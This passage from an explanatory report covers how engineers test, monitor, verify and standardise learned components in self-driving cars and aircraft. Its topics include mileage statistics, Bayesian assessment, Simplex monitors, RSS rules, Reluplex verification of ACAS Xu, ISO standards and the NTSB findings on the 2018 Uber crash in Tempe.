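Learned components are especially sensitive to such differences, which researchers call distribution shift. Training tends to lower the overall error rate by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become more common. The National Academies gave the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. A network may also depend on an accidental clue.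 One meant to distinguish bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and it could pass any test in which the bears also stood in snow. Generalisation bounds from learning theory limit how much worse a model can do on new examples, but the standard bounds also assume that those examples come from the same source as the training examples.

The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. If a detector misses people in fog, it will probably miss several in a row, and every car in the city will drive through the fog on the same morning. A million miles on a few familiar streets therefore provide less information than a million miles spread over many roads and seasons, though the rule counts them equally.

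The rule also holds only for a system that does not change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that earlier experience could be invalidated by changes in the roads or by any software update, perhaps as often as weekly. The National Academies observed that a system working among people and traffic will keep meeting new kinds of objects, and concluded that its makers must keep collecting data and retraining it. Retraining may make the car safer while weakening the statistical evidence that it is safe.

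Strigini (2025), replying on the same list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed that these assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when every mile counts in full, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything engineers learned before the road test. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues considered this unrealistic in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), since a car maker will have taken many precautions by then. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the test produces few failures or none, details that assessors invented to complete the distribution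 can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks engineers only for the beliefs they can defend. It then finds, among all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the least favourable result. In one example, engineers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and before road testing they are 90% confident that they have achieved it. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of probability lies right at the human rate. Write ε for the engineers' target rate and p for the human rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is safer than a human driver is

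0.9e^(−εn) ÷ (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).

With ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n = 69 million miles, this comes to 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The car needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence in their target, the car needs 476 million miles.

The saving depends almost entirely on the initial 90% confidence, which the road test raises by only five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggested that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, built without machine learning and verified by conventional methods. It would be hard to justify from tests of the network alone. After a single death in testing, the method would also require 3.9 billion miles to support a death rate a little under 40% of the human one, compared with 243 million under the classical calculation.

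Zhao and colleagues extended the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the strong initial belief was about the old version, and it supports the new one only through the weaker belief that the new one is no worse. A company that often retrains its system therefore needs good evidence about each change as well as a long record for the fleet.

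Even careful use of the method can mislead if the records are poor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Some logs record that the monitor made an error but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to be conservative. Even with better logs, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without a successful intervention, because the intervention prevents the crash that would have proved it necessary.

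### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Simulated driving is much cheaper than real driving. Zhao and colleagues reported that by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, 10 billion would be 36 times the mileage that Kalra and Paddock required to assess the death rate. But a simulator includes only the situations and sensor effects its builders thought to represent, and a network may respond differently to artificial images. In 2025, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still found no rigorous way to measure a simulator's realism and convert it into an estimate of risk on the road (*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*).

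Developers also choose difficult situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. In scenario-based testing, they define a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and vary the speeds, distances and weather. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) recommends fault injection as a more efficient way to test rare events. Koopman and Wagner complained that software testing was too often just a search for bugs. They thought the most complex driving algorithms remained very difficult to certify, but that engineers could apply existing safety methods to a simpler function that supervises those algorithms.

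Chosen scenarios are useful for finding faults, but they do not reveal how often the car will fail in ordinary use. For that, engineers must weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

probability of failure per scenario = Σ (frequency of scenario × chance of failure in it).

Suppose a car fails in half of all encounters with an overturned lorry, and one scenario in ten million is such an encounter. These failures add 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the car's overall chance of failure per scenario. If the car also fails once in 100,000 ordinary left turns, and these turns make up a tenth of all scenarios, they add 10⁻⁶, or 20 times as much. A test team that concentrates on overturned lorries may fix the more dramatic fault and leave most of the risk in place.

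The frequencies of rare scenarios are hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues also noted that developers have no sound rule for deciding when they have tested enough scenarios, since covering every item on a list gives no estimate of the remaining risk. Using models, they found that neither scenario-based testing nor ordinary driving is always better. Driving tends to expose the faults that cause trouble most often, while scenario tests can reach faults that a test fleet might never encounter.

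### Staged deployment and the evidence from fleets

If no feasible test can show before release whether the vehicles are safe enough, a company can release a few and expand as the evidence grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that change as experience accumulates. Bishop and colleagues later developed a version of this gradual approach using conservative Bayesian inference, and Salako and Muhammad summarised it. In this version, the company predicts safety only over a limited future period and keeps the early risk small. Each safe period then supports a stronger prediction for the next.

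Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no initial opinion who sees a fleet drive t miles without a death can have confidence t ÷ (t + s) that it will drive another s miles without one. That confidence reaches 95% only when s is no more than one nineteenth of t, so 19 million miles without a death would justify 95% confidence in just one million more. Strong evidence from before deployment would allow the fleet to grow faster, but passengers and other road users would still bear the risk while the company collected the remaining evidence.

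Large fleets make the mileage attainable. In the 2025 mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that judging a fleet already on the road is a different problem from deciding whether to allow it there. Accident statistics show that most types of large airliner have proved safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to decide whether it will be one of the exceptions.

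A fleet also needs far fewer miles to support conclusions about injuries than about deaths. Over 100 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 US rates would have about 77 reported injuries and one death. If a driverless fleet had half as many injuries over that distance, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Having no deaths would prove little, because human drivers would also go that far without a death about a third of the time. The zero-failure rule would show only that the fleet's death rate was below three per 100 million miles, almost three times the human average. Showing that a fleet had half the human death rate would take more than a billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's method.

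Even the injury comparison requires a fair human baseline. Kalra and Paddock noted that many injuries go unreported, and that the US death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Koopman warned that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison, such as one between their own driving in low-risk conditions and an average that includes dangerous ones. A good average can also hide a shift of risk from, say, passengers to pedestrians.

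## Could engineers verify the model, or limit the damage it could do?

Testing alone could not justify trust in a learned component, so engineers looked for designs that needed less trust. Some added a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned one and overrides it when it reaches a limit. Others tried formal verification, using a program to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in some range. These methods have worked best where a few numbers, such as distance, speed and heading, describe the danger, and much less well for networks that recognise pedestrians in camera images.

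### A certified controller as backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha devised the Simplex architecture, a well-known design for runtime monitoring. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A simpler, certified controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between the two.

The monitor has to switch to the certified controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes a switching rule based on a Lyapunov function, a number V calculated from the aircraft's state that is zero in steady flight and rises as the aircraft departs from it. Before flight, engineers prove that the certified controller will bring V back down from any state in which V is at most some value c. In flight, the monitor recalculates V at every step. The untrusted controller flies the aircraft while V is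 well below c, and the certified controller takes over when V gets too close to c.

The safety margin depends on the delay between checks. If the untrusted controller can raise V by at most d before the next check, the monitor must switch to the certified controller as soon as V exceeds c − d. Engineers then need to verify the certified controller, the monitor and the switch, but they can treat the untrusted controller as a black box.

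Adaptive flight control was an obvious use for this design. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, with a neural network that helped the pilot keep control after the loss of some control surfaces. But adaptive control had a bad history, including the fatal crash of NASA's X-15 rocket plane. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, January 2018) reported that nobody had yet certified adaptive control software for commercial airspace.

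Rushby thought Simplex would suit adaptive control of an undamaged aircraft. A conventional flight controller often has as many as 30 groups of settings for different speeds, heights and weights, and engineers must certify each one. A backup that only has to be safe, not efficient, could work with far fewer. The adaptive controller would fly the aircraft efficiently within the limits that the backup protects.

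Simplex is less help when an aircraft is damaged, and coping with damage was one of the main reasons for wanting adaptive control. The proof about the backup assumes an intact aircraft. If part of a wing is missing, the monitor may hand control to the backup just when the aircraft needs the adaptive controller. Engineers could design the system to remove the limits after damage, but then either an automatic switch or a pilot would have to determine that damage had occurred. Rushby believed that nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one.

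The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a published practice, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. The practice calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, such as a command to climb or land. It also covers the data that reach the monitor, because a monitor with bad inputs may trigger the switch too late or not at all.

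### A safe distance for cars

Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, set out a safety target for self-driving cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The target was one death per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the paper's own figure for human drivers. Road testing could not confirm a rate that low, so the paper proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that the car's decisions must obey however its software makes them.

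The RSS rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. They formalise common-sense principles such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is limited. They do not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

The rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind accelerates during its response time and then brakes more gently than the car in front. The smallest safe gap between them is

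d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the most the rear car will accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

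Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Take a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. Then

d ≈ 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres.

With these values, the 40-metre gap in Sini and Violante's braking scenario is safe and the 12-metre gap is dangerous.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it will not hit the car in front is by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has enough room for the proper response, because the formula for the safe gap allows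 for it. The car therefore either returns to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument then applies again.

The proof depends on the chosen values and no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Engineers could protect against this by setting b_max very high, but the last term of the formula would then shrink towards zero, and the car would have to treat moving traffic as if it were standing still. In the example, the required gap would grow to about 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because the values determine how much risk from other drivers a car may ignore.

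*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the rules were written as equations of motion, not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the rules for driving in a straight line and used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following these rules do not collide.

### Knowing when the car has reached the limit

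A proof about RSS assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct. If the true gap in the example is 20 metres but the car's vision network estimates 30, the rule permits a dangerous situation. If the network misses the car ahead, the rule has no gap to check. A monitor that gets its information from the same network as the driving software will have the same errors.

Aircraft have an advantage over cars here, because engineers can use conventional methods to assess the instruments that measure speed and attitude, and a Lyapunov function may need few other inputs. For a car, the most important fact may be that someone is about to step into the road, which no simple instrument measures. Even for aircraft, though, Nguyen listed knowing what to monitor, and what to infer from it, as an unsolved problem in adaptive flight control.

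In March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash involved both unreliable perception and a missing backup. According to Ladkin, the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds before the impact. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own automatic braking system, but this had been switched off in favour of Uber's, which braked only a fraction of a second before the car hit her. Volvo's system might not have saved her, but it could have provided a separate check on Uber's software.

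To address the problem of perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that at least two independent sensing systems, working in different ways, should be able to detect every object. If two systems each miss a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They therefore estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. This would greatly reduce the driving needed, but it depends on the failures being independent, and the experiments with separately written programs had shown that this assumption can be very unsafe. Heavy rain, for example, can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

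Engineers can also give the monitor an easier task than the main system has. The planner may need to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but an emergency brake only needs to detect that something solid is in the way. This avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian, but it produces more false alarms, so the car brakes hard more often without need. Monitors are therefore most convincing when the system has a safe fallback that causes little disruption. A car on a motorway cannot stop every time the monitor raises an alarm, as a slow delivery robot can.

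### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The best-known attempt to prove that a safety-critical network behaves correctly concerned ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems then in development for several types of aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds and directions of travel, and the previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

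Engineers first built this collision avoidance logic without a neural network. They calculated a score for every advisory in millions of possible situations and stored the scores in a table of several hundred gigabytes. They cut the table to about 2 gigabytes by removing entries where the scores changed smoothly, but it was still too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on older hardware. They trained a network to reproduce the table's 600 million scores, and the network took up 2.4 megabytes.

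The best two advisories often had nearly equal scores, so a small error in the network's scores could reverse their order. With an ordinary measure of error, the network gave the same turning advisory as the table in only 72–74% of cases. Julian and colleagues then penalized errors more heavily when they could change which advisory came first, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

The single network was about 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft would reach the same height. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000, against 1.47 for the table. The researchers recognised that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every situation, and suggested formal proof as a possible route to certification.

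### How Reluplex worked

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues attempted such proofs on an early prototype of the 45 networks. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons called rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

If engineers knew which ReLUs were passing on their inputs and which were outputting zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard software can solve. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

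The program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the desired property. It extends the simplex method for linear problems, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It first ignores the ReLU rule, then repairs violations one at a time. It also calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's input, which often determine whether a ReLU is on or off. If it repairs the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each state. An input that satisfies all the conditions is a counterexample to the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

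A network with two ReLUs shows why this can be quick. Suppose its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The first ReLU's input is between 0 and 1, so it outputs x. The second's input is between −1 and 0, so it outputs zero. The total is therefore x, which cannot exceed 1, and the program doesn't need to split the problem into cases. If x can range from −1 to 1, the program needs two cases, one for positive x and one for negative x.

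Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most or all of the networks. The table lists some of the properties, with the total running time for the cases that finished.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
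| Under the same conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
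| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network, covering all ten properties. It proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in five. Of the counterexamples, 35 were to the same property and turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were deliberately biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

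These results went well beyond earlier work, which had verified networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. But for speed, Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a correct answer.

### Proofs about outputs and proofs about collisions

Proving that the network will give a particular output does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The property about an intruder directly ahead applies when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and each is flying at about 1,000 feet per second. They would close that gap in less than a second. If they were at the same height, the turn would come too late, even though the network is certain to output a turn command.

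Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They made the problem easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to see whether the system could have reached it from a safe distance. To make the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding.

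The search usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one case, the drone was moving away from the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned the drone back into that path. Random simulation would rarely have found such cases. In 1.5 million random encounters at a constant height, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision, and when the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07.

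Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs was safe when the drone flew between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Their method only runs the network on a finite list of inputs, so it works for a network of any size or design if the list is short enough. This makes it promising for controllers with a few inputs, but a camera image has thousands, which produce too many combinations to check.

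### Proving something about a pedestrian detector

ACAS Xu gave engineers properties they could write as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. A vision network has no equivalent, since nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, as the critics of ISO 26262 had pointed out. Researchers therefore prove something weaker. Local robustness is the most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). For an image x₀ that belongs to class c, it requires

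f(x) = c for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

No change smaller than ε may alter the answer. A proof of this rules out some failures, including deliberate attacks that alter each pixel slightly. But it covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so it does not show that the network will recognise the same person after they take two steps forward, which changes the pixels far more than ε allows. The proof also relies on a person to label x₀ as a pedestrian, in place of a definition of "pedestrian".

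Defenders of verification can answer that partial properties are still worth proving, just as partial specifications are worth writing. They have also found ways to state richer properties. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers joined it to a second network that generates the runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and engineers can state what the steering should be for each range of positions. The proof then covers a whole range of views, but only those the generator can produce, so it would not cover a wet runway at dusk if the generator never produces one.

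### Verification in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition shows progress most clearly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. The ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, are now a routine benchmark with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The best tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds on every neuron's value, and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

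The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while each ACAS Xu network had about 13,000. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because the problems also differed in how much of the input could change. Some problems for the large network allowed a change to only one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The competition also included an object detector, the kind of network a car would need, but it took images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and the team that proposed it had replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. A tool had to show that at least one box in the detector's output would still identify the same object after small changes to the image.

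Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One group of networks in the competition was trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one of them classified 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, the best tool could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35% of all images. These accuracy levels are far too low for a car.

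Verification tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times, and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. An aviation authority would therefore also need a reason to trust the verifier. Researchers are working on tools that write out each proof so that a simpler program can check it, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

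## What new standards did the car industry write?

Tests, monitors and proofs each dealt with part of the problem, but car makers still had no agreed rules for deciding when a car with learned components was safe enough. Some engineers wanted to amend the software requirements of ISO 26262. Others wrote a companion standard for accidents without any malfunction. A third group preferred to let each company choose its own design, but require it to argue in writing that its vehicle was safe. They disagreed about how much a standard could usefully prescribe while the technology was still changing.

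### Rewriting the software requirements

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262. They kept its reliance on rigorous development and worked out what rigour would mean for a component built with machine learning.

Their first addition was a decision gate that would require a team to show that conventional programming could not meet a safety requirement before using machine learning for it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" would pass the gate, because nobody can fully define a pedestrian. Engineers can precisely specify "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" and meet it with radar or a laser scanner, so that requirement would fail. A team could often use the obstacle requirement instead, since a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for pedestrians. But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it needs to identify which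 one is a person.

For a component that passed the gate, developers would write the strongest partial specification they could. They would also require the data to include more examples of situations where an error would be more dangerous. A partial specification might include the rule that any upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. This rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also depends on "arm" and "leg", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

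Invariants avoid that difficulty. An invariant is a change g to an image I that should not alter the detector's answer F:

F(g(I)) = F(I).

A system that detects pedestrians should still detect them if the contents of the picture move one pixel to the right or if a little snow is added. Engineers can test such invariants without defining a pedestrian, and can use the same changes to produce new training images.

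Other additions dealt with the opacity of machine learning models. Developers would have to choose the most interpretable type of model that could do the job, or justify a different choice. They would also have to show that the features the model relied on were causally related to the answer. The average brightness of an image, for example, might predict pedestrians in one collection of photographs but would not be a sound basis for detecting them on the road. Developers would examine why the model passed a test as well as why it failed one, since it might have passed for the wrong reason.

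Test failures were harder to fit into ISO 26262, which treats every failed software test as serious because programmers can remove any error they know about. A trained detector usually fails some tests no matter how long developers work on it. Salay and Czarnecki proposed allowing an error rate that depended on the ASIL and designing the rest of the system to cope with the remaining errors. For example, if the detector was unsure about an object under eight feet tall, the car could treat it as a pedestrian. Someone would still have to judge what error rate to allow for each ASIL.

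Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that many of their requirements depended on unfinished research. The second edition of ISO 26262, published later in 2018, had no comparable set of requirements for machine learning.

### Harm without a malfunction

Meanwhile, ISO was preparing a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It issued a preliminary specification in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation, as when a pothole sets off an airbag. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

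The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Engineers do not know the scenario | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a camera-based braking system fails to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of plywood across the road, because the plywood hides most of their body. The scenario is in area 3 until someone thinks of it or sees it happen. When a test car meets such a person and brakes late, engineers record the scenario and it moves to area 2. They might then add similar images to the training data, or let the radar trigger the brakes for any solid object ahead. If the car now stops in time in new tests with different board sizes,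 speeds and lighting, the scenario moves to area 1.

A scenario can also move back out of area 1. Retraining the detector on plywood may make it worse at recognising people with umbrellas, and engineers who do not repeat the umbrella tests will wrongly believe this scenario is still in area 1. New objects appear on the roads after a car goes on sale, so the 2022 standard covers both development and monitoring in service.

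Area 3 is the main difficulty, because engineers cannot list what they do not know. They can record how often test drives still produce surprises, and a falling rate suggests the area is shrinking. But rare surprises, like rare failures, take a very long time to appear.

Salay and Czarnecki pointed out a different gap while ISO 21448 was still in preparation. The standard covered the limits of sensors and algorithms in hazard analysis and whole-vehicle testing, but it contained no guidance for software developers. It therefore supplemented the vehicle-level part of ISO 26262 and left the software requirements largely unchanged.

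### What investigators found in Tempe

The crash in Tempe in March 2018 became the main test case for these arguments. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the software's outputs as the car, travelling at about 44 mph, approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

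| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
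| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings.

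When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking, and to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, braking within the software's limit could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. It was designed to slow gradually instead, but the investigators could not tell whether it started to do so before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

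The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid her.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The division that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and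 weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

The crash was strong evidence for the approach in ISO 21448. The car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the software suppressed the brakes as designed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber therefore knew this happened and had trained its operators for it, but had not designed its software to handle it.

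The findings also strengthened the case for an independent backup. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its own automatic braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham, a British research group, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply. Uber had switched off Volvo's system because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's engineers solved both problems with Volvo after the crash.

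The evidence against neural networks themselves is weaker. The unstable classifications probably came from learned components, but people had decided to discard the tracking history, ignore pedestrians outside crossings and delay the brakes. An assessor could have found all three decisions by reading the design. Requirements for software alone would not have covered the distracted operator, the unwatched recordings or the missing safety department. Engineers who wanted a single argument covering the vehicle, its operators and the company could cite all of these failures.

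US regulation had not required such an argument. The national road-safety regulator asked developers to report voluntarily on their approach to safety and did not publish evaluations of what they submitted. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted a safety report, while 62 held permits to test automated vehicles in California.

### What the companies could agree on

In July 2019, eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and the Chinese technology company Baidu, published the white paper "Safety First for Automated Driving". BMW's announcement, *Automotive and mobility industry leaders publish first of its kind framework* (Ederer), described it as a non-binding framework for developing, testing and validating automated passenger cars. The white paper covered Levels 3 and 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering society. A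 Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within the conditions it is designed for.

The paper set out twelve principles and derived from them the capabilities a car needs, the elements that provide those capabilities, and a general architecture that combines the elements. It treated safe design and testing as complementary, and covered deep neural networks in a separate appendix. According to vbw's *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), a set of slides on the paper, the goal was a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving, a standard from a German government ethics commission. But the average depends on where people drive, and the slides listed German motorways, Chinese cities and the United States among the possible comparisons.

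The companies agreed only on a minimum. In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a set of slides for the parts supplier Continental, Lanyi and Syguda (2019) wrote that a complete safety case for a real product would depend heavily on its operating domain and would always need additional measures. VentureBeat noted that the companies' paper was, according to its abstract, a summary of widely known methods. The paper is therefore a useful record of what rival companies accepted in 2019, but it gave an assessor little basis for rejecting a car. ISO used it as the starting point for a technical report in 2020, and later for a specification on automated driving, ISO/TS 5083.

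### UL 4600 and the required argument

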